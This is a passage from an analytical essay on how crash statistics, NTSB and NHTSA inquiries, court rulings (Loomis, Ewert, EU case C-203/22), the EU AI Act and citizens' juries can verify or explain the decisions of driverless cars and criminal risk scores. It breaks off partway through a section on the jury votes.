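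Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tackled this problem in *Rise of the machines*, a July study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the companies' descriptions of what had happened. After removing duplicates from 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, they had 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, those that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris, and two more that had no usable description.

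For each of the remaining 736 incidents, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand. They answered yes if an airbag went off, but considered a report unlikely if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases on which they didn't. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted every maybe as a crash, which raises the driverless cars' crash rate.

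Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over 49.96 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

A count of 64 crashes is fairly small, and luck could have made it higher or lower. If a fleet with a constant crash rate drove the same distance many times, its count would typically vary by about the square root of the average. The square root of 64 is 8, and allowing twice that in each direction gives a range of 48 to 80. The exact calculation gives 49 to 82, or 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 203 crashes, so luck can't explain the difference.

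The researchers' judgement is a more serious source of error, because many descriptions were vague or partly blacked out. They judged 308 of Waymo's driverless incidents not reportable. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, 139 of those (45%) would have to be reportable. Across all the companies, the federal data mention police involvement in 16% of the incidents judged not reportable. Adding 16% of the 308 would bring Waymo's total of reportable incidents to about 113, and its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

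### Where the comparison is weaker

The advantage varied a lot between cities. The ranges below show how far luck alone could have moved Waymo's rate.

| City | Waymo's miles | Crashes | Waymo's rate per million (95% range) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | −35% |
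| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | +3% |

The two crashes in Austin are too few to support a conclusion. In San Francisco, the top of the range for Waymo's crash rate is only just below the human rate. But the human rate there covers an urban region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. Dense streets usually have more crashes per mile, so the study may well understate Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

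The mix of cities hardly affects the overall result. Weighting each city's human rate by the miles Waymo drove there gives an overall human rate of 3.84 instead of 4.06, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

Driverless Waymos didn't use freeways in this period, so Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of the human figures too. The result therefore doesn't cover roads where human drivers in these areas had 22% of their crashes. On the remaining streets, Waymo's cars may have spent more of their time on slow streets than human drivers did. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, but nobody has published the mileage needed to check whether this explains the difference.

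Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, but 31 of its 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it. An empty car lowers the injury rate because there is nobody inside to be hurt, which benefits the public but isn't evidence of better driving. The rate for all crashes is less affected by this, because an empty car can still hit things.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists at a 19% higher rate than human drivers, but that figure is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

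These results apply only to Waymo. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the study's standard, but it didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major operator that releases its driverless mileage. Companies with good records have the most reason to publish them, so Waymo's figures probably don't represent the industry. Waymo also supplies the mileage itself, but an honest mistake wouldn't matter much, since 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven less than 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

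### Waymo's own benchmark

Waymo publishes a larger comparison, covering all 271.3 million miles. It counts every crash in which someone reported an injury, however slight and whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate.

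Waymo's researchers estimated the human benchmark of 3.77 from police records and mileage estimates. Kristofer Kusano, one of the researchers, told Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, that they filtered the data by vehicle type, road type and location. They kept passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates, then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also divided the police figure by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%.

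Location affects the human benchmark much more than unreported crashes do. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues has 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the choice of streets and vehicles, since Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the busy parts of the city and the IIHS study uses the whole region. Waymo's benchmark is closer to where its cars drive, but it also makes them look much safer. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the uncorrected IIHS figure.

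Both comparisons favour the cars, so a city can be fairly confident that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets, but less confident about any exact percentage. Waymo also answers the objection about empty cars with airbag figures, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were 82% less frequent too.

Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes them the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary driving with Waymos would reduce crashes. The comparison doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person, and neither study was designed to measure that.

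### What an update does to the record

Waymo's crash figures pool all its software and hardware versions, so they may not match the crash rate of the cars now on the road. Retraining a network can change many weights at once, so an update that fixes one fault could introduce another.

Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over 15 million miles, the old version would have about 10 such crashes and the new one about 20. If Waymo flagged any update that reached 16 crashes over that distance, it would flag about 5% of harmless updates and miss about 16% of those that doubled the rate. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so it would take about a month to drive 15 million miles if every car had the update. By then, the update would have caused about ten extra injury crashes.

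The published total would barely show the change. Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 82% for the miles up to March, and the figure was still 82% in June. If the injury rate had doubled throughout those three months, the June figure would have fallen only to about 79%, because four-fifths of the miles had been driven before then. A city would learn much more about the cars it has now from figures for each version, or at least for each quarter.

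Deaths are so rare that a single version of the software is unlikely ever to build a convincing record. At its mid-2026 pace, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and it would have to do so with no deaths and no important software changes. Kalra and Paddock warned in 2016 that verifying changes in performance would take many millions of miles, and they recommended rules that adapt as the technology develops.

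A long record provides some evidence about how well a company develops and tests its cars. Teoh and Kidd found a crash rate 64% below the human one in a 2017 study of Google's cars, and a 2024 study by Waymo's researchers found a rate 55% below. The IIHS result of 68% suggests that the advantage has lasted through years of changes. It is therefore reasonable to expect the next version to be good too, but less so as the changes get larger. Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would start carrying passengers in cities including Las Vegas, which isn't one of the five in the safety figures. Both the vehicle and the streets there would be new to the record. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready.

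A risk score is easier to verify in this respect because its formula stays the same from year to year unless the vendor changes the weights, although the people it rates may have changed.

### When a record can stand in for an explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended judging opaque systems by their results. He was writing about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies moods, but doctors could still test whether such drugs helped. Theories of why a treatment ought to work have often been wrong, so London argued that demonstrated reliability at a specific task can matter more than an explanation. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it could harm patients.

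The argument works well for injury crashes. They happen often enough to measure, they can be observed whatever the car decided, and everyone agrees that fewer is better. If a car injures far fewer people than the drivers it replaces, it would be strange to keep it off the road because nobody can explain its neural network.

Comparing crash rates works less well for mistakes that rarely end in a crash. Turnbull mentions reports of Waymos driving past stopped school buses in Atlanta, a city where Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 87% below its benchmark. Most cars that pass a stopped bus don't hit anyone, so the city has to count encounters with buses separately.

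Risk scores in sentencing are harder to check than a car's crash rate because the court never sees what a detained person would have done if released. Suppose 400 defendants score as high risk. The court detains 300 and releases 100, and 50 of those released reoffend. If none of the other 300 would have reoffended, the high rating was right for only 12.5% of the defendants. If all of them would have, it was right for 87.5%. The court can't assume that the two groups are alike, since the judge chose whom to detain. Ten times as many defendants in the same proportions would leave the range just as wide, whereas every extra million miles makes a car's crash rate more certain. Comparing strict and lenient judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for bail, can narrow the range, but only with further assumptions.

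A court can more easily test whether giving judges a score improves their decisions overall. The randomised trial in Dane County tested this and found no significant difference, so courts don't yet have the kind of record London had in mind. London's warning about giving up accuracy also applies less to courts, because simple public formulas predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

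## Inquiries into single decisions by crash investigators and courts

When a car kills someone, the family may want to know why it failed to stop, which a crash rate can't show. In the United States, two federal agencies look into such questions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but can't order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can order recalls. A defendant who wants to know why their risk score is high usually has to ask the court using it.

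### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs, which recorded how the software had classified her and the path it predicted for her.

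| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
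| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted its path from how that type of object normally moves. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, it predicted travel along the lane. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, as the discarded positions would have shown.

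The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such cases while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no warning during that second. Afterwards, the software could brake hard only if this would avoid the collision completely. Hard braking wouldn't have done so, and the system instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

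The logged speeds allow a rough calculation of what would have saved Herzberg. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped by slowing at about 4 metres per second squared, below Uber's limit of 7. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away, and stopping would have taken about 27 metres even if it had immediately braked at the limit. Removing the one-second delay would therefore not have prevented the collision by itself, but predicting her path from her movement a second and a half earlier would have.

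Volvo and Uber, which both had an interest in the results, ran their own counterfactual tests. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled whenever its own system was driving. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her walk and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

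### What the Tempe logs left unexplained

The logs are much more useful for explaining why the car didn't brake than for explaining why it misclassified Herzberg. Engineers had written the rules for discarding positions and delaying braking, so Uber could describe them. The classification log records the label at each moment, but not what in the sensor data changed it from "vehicle" to "bicycle".

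The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributes the failure of Uber's test vehicle to classify Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, before it killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. But the investigators also describe how the software could predict the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The missing allowance therefore explains the bad predictions better than it explains the wrong classifications. Explaining those would require rerunning the classifier on altered recordings, for example with the bicycle she was pushing removed.

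A smaller gap is that the investigators couldn't tell, because of a communication delay, whether the slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

Uber supplied the data. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the driving system: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a technical adviser from Volvo. This arrangement gives investigators the expertise they need, but it also gives the company a part in the inquiry. NTSB could check Uber's record of how the car had moved against Volvo's own recorders, which covered the same seconds and agreed with it. Only Uber's log contained the classifications, but they were embarrassing to Uber, which is some reason to believe them.

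The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including its poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, and listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight as further factors. Although they described the software's behaviour in detail, their conclusions were mostly about people, and several of the lessons would have been the same whatever had caused the wrong labels.

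The NTSB's conclusions have limited legal force. The agency doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, so no trial examined the software's role.

NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing such systems on public roads. NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied in time. But NTSB rated the response unacceptable, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, a post by Koopman, a researcher who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years.

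### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, and there was no crash.

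The most obvious cause was a person's mistake, which was clear at once from the record of the question and the answer. A heat map of the network's inputs would not have shown it, and an auditor who tested only the network would have missed it.

The worker's answer leaves much unexplained. The software had detected enough to stop the car, but the car apparently drove on because of a one-word answer from a person a thousand miles away. Engineers could replay the encounter once with the answer "Yes" and once without any answer to see whether the car would have stayed stopped. They could also show the same footage to many remote workers and count the wrong answers. If most of them got it wrong, the fault would lie in what the screen showed rather than in one worker's attention.

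School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so investigators have evidence from a source other than Waymo. In the Tempe crash, only Uber had recorded the most important evidence.

### Waymo's explanation and its recall

NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a news report about a Waymo in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars in December and had announced a fix by January.

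Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of the company's cars did not stay stopped for school buses. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped took precedence. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

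If this is right, an update introduced a fault that could not have shown up in the cars' long record, since the earlier miles were driven on different software. Koopman raised this possibility. An engineer with the software could easily test the explanation by restoring the old prediction component, leaving everything else unchanged and replaying the recorded encounters. If the cars then waited, Waymo had found a real cause.

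Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving near its buses during pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether a recall had solved the problem of school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations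 since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept its total count confidential. The agency hasn't concluded that the fix failed.

### What it would take to verify the fix

Most incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't show the fix did nothing, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. Suppose the cars illegally passed 20 buses in 50,000 encounters before the fix and 30 in 300,000 afterwards. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, even though the rate of illegal passes fell from 4 to 1 per 10,000 encounters.

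A regulator therefore needs the number of encounters as well as the number of incidents. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA (2025) asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. With these answers, the agency can calculate an incident rate for each version. Neither the public nor the school districts have this data.

Waymo's reply about citations is weak evidence because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a person catches it. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. Citations would also fall in the summer because schools close. A better count would use bus cameras in several cities, or a search of Waymo's recordings by someone outside the company.

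Even a record with no violations takes a long time to become convincing. At the hypothetical rate of 4 in 10,000, the old software passed one bus in 2,500. To show with 95% confidence that a new version passes fewer than one in 25,000, the fleet would need 75,000 encounters without a violation. A major update would restart the count unless tests showed that it hadn't changed how the cars behave around buses.

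Running the new software on recordings of old encounters is quicker, but the recordings come from a car that drove on. If the new software keeps the car still, the recording no longer matches what the cameras would see, so engineers have to simulate the rest of the scene.

The agency also has to sort the later incidents by cause. Waymo may have fixed the priority-vehicle fault completely. If so, the remote worker's answer caused the January incident in Austin, and the fix worked as Waymo described but still did not protect the children. Parents need verification that the cars wait for school buses, whatever caused the earlier failures.

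Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall. Waymo has maintained from the start that its cars did better than people. Koopman roughly calculates that they did perhaps ten times worse. Neither claim can be settled without a published count of how many times the cars encountered stopped buses.

### *Loomis* and the right to check a score

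Courts have also been asked for the reasons behind risk scores, and the best-known American case came from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the risk assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

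Loomis argued that using the score at his sentencing violated his right to due process. He objected that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that it described groups of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. On accuracy, the justices reasoned that he had seen the questions and answers behind his score and could have corrected any wrong answers. On group data, they held that a sentence informed by such data is still individual as long as the score is only one factor among several. On sex, they accepted that including it makes the predictions more accurate, since men and women reoffend at different rates, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing him.

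The court also set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that would support the sentence without it. Any report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk people, not particular individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority defendants as high risk;
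- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

The court's reply to the first argument was inadequate, because checking the answers entered into COMPAS would reveal whether someone else's arrests were in the file, but not whether the software had added the answers up wrongly or given them an absurd weight. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had asked at the hearing how it worked and got few answers, yet the majority had refused to let the company file a brief.

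The requirement to give other reasons is also easy to satisfy, because a judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the crime or the defendant's record, even if the score was the deciding factor. The warnings don't help much either, since they advise caution but don't specify how far to discount a score of 8. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### *Ewert* and the duty to validate

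Canada's Supreme Court put more of the burden on the government. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools that the prison service used in decisions such as security classification and parole. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and he argued that nobody knew whether they worked for people like him.

Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), most of the judges held that this duty covers the results of such tools, and that the service had broken the law. The service had known about the concerns since 2000 but kept using the tools without researching whether the concerns were justified. The judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

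For Ewert, it was enough to show that the service had good reason to doubt the tools and hadn't checked them. He didn't have to prove that the tools were biased or show what was wrong with his own scores. No prisoner could realistically do that, because it takes data on outcomes for large numbers of people. In *Loomis*, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study led only to a warning.

The court only declared that the service had failed in its duty. It left the service to do the research and to stop using a tool if the results required it. Even a tool that passed this research could be wrong about Ewert himself.

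The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice*, published in October 2026, is the final report of a project on the subject and includes recommendations for Canadian lawmakers to consider. In 2020, the commission studied American pretrial risk scores for lessons that Canada could use.

### The European ruling on credit scores

A European court has gone further on explanation, in a case about a phone contract that would have cost about €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked how the check had worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

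In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that a company that makes an automated decision about a customer must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand them. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

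That is a counterfactual test. For the defendant in the toy example, who scored 0.80, such an explanation could be "With few prior arrests, your score would have been 0.30, and at 25 or older it would have been 0.50." He could understand it without the formula, and an expert with access to the system could confirm it in a minute. The British credit experiment gives some support to the judges' doubts about formulas, since people who saw the exact rule challenged fewer of the bad refusals. But a defendant with an expert witness would also want the formula, because a few examples of changed data may leave out the change that matters.

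The ruling also requires a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret to give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from disclosure. Nobody did anything similar in *Loomis*, where the weights stayed secret from the judges as well as the defendant.

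The ruling is not a precedent for sentencing. The GDPR doesn't cover the processing of personal data in criminal prosecutions, which falls under a separate directive. The right also applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, and a judge makes the final decision about a sentence. The requirement that a decision be solely automated may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

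### Article 86 and the postponement

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right would reach criminal justice, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes some assessments of the risk of reoffending and tools that help judges apply the law to facts.

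Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a decision by a judge who has seen a score. A person hit by a driverless car can't use it, because the right is limited to that list and the Act leaves vehicles mainly to separate safety rules.

The right under Article 86 was due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. In the European Commission's draft, the postponement applies to the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets the duties for them. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies.

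A lawyer could therefore argue that people have had the right since August. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and it's hard to see how anyone could enforce it if the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The delay matters in practice under either reading, because the postponed duties include keeping logs and giving users enough information to interpret a system's output. An organisation without those logs and that information may be unable to give a meaningful explanation. Anyone planning to rely on Article 86 should expect to wait until December 2027.

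### Why the proposed evidence rule won't help at sentencing

In the United States, a committee of the federal courts has proposed adding Rule 707 to the Federal Rules of Evidence. An expert witness must show that an opinion rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid this test by presenting a machine's output without an expert. Rule 707 would apply the same test to the output, except when it comes from a simple scientific instrument.

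The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule isn't in force. The Supreme Court would have to approve it, and Congress would then have a period in which to block it. Under the usual timetable, it could take effect on December 1, 2027 at the earliest.

It could matter in a trial about a car crash, where a company might offer its software's reconstruction of the event as evidence. It would do almost nothing for a defendant like Loomis. Except for the rules on privilege, such as the confidentiality of talks with a lawyer, the federal evidence rules don't apply at sentencing or bail hearings, where courts use risk scores. Many states have similar exceptions. Judges at these hearings can consider almost any information that seems reliable enough, and nobody has to prove that the method behind a risk score works.

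Due process still protects defendants from being sentenced on false information, but they generally have to show that the information was false, which is difficult if the method is secret.

### Should judges demand explanations?

Deeks argues in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that judges are well placed to demand more explanation. A sentencing judge has to give reasons, doesn't want a higher court to reverse the sentence, and must protect due process. If judges insisted on explanations, vendors would have to produce them. Courts could develop the standards case by case, with different kinds of explanation for judges, juries and defendants. Deeks also thinks it is better for public officials to shape these tools than to leave them to private companies.

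She acknowledges that explanations can be expensive, can expose trade secrets and may require a less accurate model. The loss of accuracy is a minor worry for risk scores, since simple public formulas predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. A bigger difficulty is that judges have shown little interest in asking for explanations. The Wisconsin justices heard a case directly about a secret formula and required only warnings, and the Pennsylvania judges who called their state's score useless had little reason to ask how it worked.

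Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the post-hoc explanations judges would get don't reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and that different procedures can give different explanations of the same decision. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and say that people can't plan around them and courts can't use them to decide whether anyone deserves blame. They would rather require an interpretable model, or else admit openly that an opaque one is worth using for its accuracy.

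SHAP, a feature attribution method, explains a decision about someone by comparing them with a reference person, and its answer depends on which reference person is used. A judge who asked only for "an explanation" might therefore get one chosen to favor the side that paid for it.

The objection is weaker against a counterfactual test on the system that made the decision, because both sides can reproduce the result. Babic and Cohen are right that no single explanation is *the* reason, since several changes to the inputs might each lower the score. A court can handle this by letting the defendant choose which changes to test.

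Deeks and her critics therefore disagree less about sentencing than they seem to. A judge could demand reasons, as she advises, and refuse a post-hoc summary when the formula itself would suffice, as they advise. A driving network has no readable formula, so investigators have to rely on logs, written rules and reruns, which were enough in Tempe to find several things worth changing.

### What each inquiry can compel

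A regulator can demand detailed evidence about individual driving decisions, as NHTSA did in its letter to Waymo. The agency asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after, footage of any remote assistance, and a rendering of the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. It also wanted a list of every relevant design change since March 2020 and a short explanation of each decision, with further views of the software's perception and planning if the video didn't make the behaviour clear. Failing to answer can bring fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

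In the letter's 12 numbered requests, the agency does not ask for the network's weights or a means of rerunning it. The agency can compare Waymo's explanation with the video and the planned path, but Waymo still runs the experiments that would test that explanation. A regulator therefore depends on the company's candour, which is why it is so damaging when a company withholds details of a collision, as Cruise did in 2023.

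| | What it can obtain | What it can order | What the affected person or the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Company logs and recordings, by subpoena if necessary | Nothing; it makes recommendations | A detailed public report, usually after a year or more |
| NHTSA | Video, planned paths, software versions, numbers of encounters, explanations | A recall, and fines for not answering | A summary, with some counts kept confidential |
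| Wisconsin's courts in *Loomis* | The answers behind the score; the court did not obtain the weights | A new sentence | The defendant's own answers and scores |
| EU data protection authorities and courts after C-203/22 | The procedure actually applied, with trade secrets disclosed to the authority or court | Disclosure to the person affected | An explanation that an ordinary person can follow |

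It is odd that the Tempe crash was explained in more detail than the risk score in *Loomis*, because a risk score is much easier to explain. The Tempe investigators spent 20 months on a crash involving a system with lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, and worked out what the software had registered at intervals of a fraction of a second. In *Loomis*, a formula with six inputs gave the defendant a high risk rating, which went to the judge, and nobody in the case could explain how the formula had produced it.

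Courts have the legal power to investigate a single decision, since they can order people to produce documents and can keep trade secrets under seal. But the NTSB has specialists whose job is to find out what happened, and its inquiries don't depend on whether the victim can afford an expert. A sentencing judge has a full docket, and the defendant may not know what to ask for.

A court could test a score without seeing the formula. The agency that produced the score has the software, so the judge could order the agency to enter the defendant's answers again, with any changes the defence asks for, and report the new scores. Ten or twenty reruns would show how the disputed arrests or the defendant's age had affected the rating. They would reveal little about the vendor's secret formula, although thousands of reruns might allow someone to reconstruct it. If a rerun with the original answers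 produced a different score from the one in the file, the court would have found an error that Loomis could not have found by checking his answers.

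## What the public asks for, in surveys and citizens' juries

Judges and regulators who demand explanations do so partly on the public's behalf. If a system that people can understand makes more mistakes than an opaque one, the public also suffers from the extra mistakes. Researchers have therefore asked people how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

### Two juries in Manchester and Coventry

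A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence on a policy question and then votes. In February 2019, two English juries each spent five days on AI and explanations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, co-sponsored the juries while writing guidance on the subject with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) reports the results, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) analyses them in more detail.

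The organisers chose 36 jurors, 18 for each city, from 451 applicants and paid them £500 each. The jurors roughly matched England's population in age, sex, ethnicity and education, and their opinions resembled the public's. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 were "not very" or "not at all" comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate.

One witness described the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another covered data protection law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield argued for putting explanations first. The jurors considered four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. In each, they chose between three imaginary systems. System A was 75% accurate, and people could trace its reasoning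 from start to end. System B was 85% accurate, and people could learn which factors mattered but not how. System C was 95% accurate and came with no explanation.

| Scenario | Chose A (full explanation) | Chose B (partial) | Chose C (none) | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
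| Rehabilitation of offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

System A makes 25 mistakes in every 100 decisions and system C makes 5. In the criminal justice scenario, 15 jurors accepted five times as many mistakes in return for a full explanation. Almost nobody did in the medical scenarios.

### Why the votes differed

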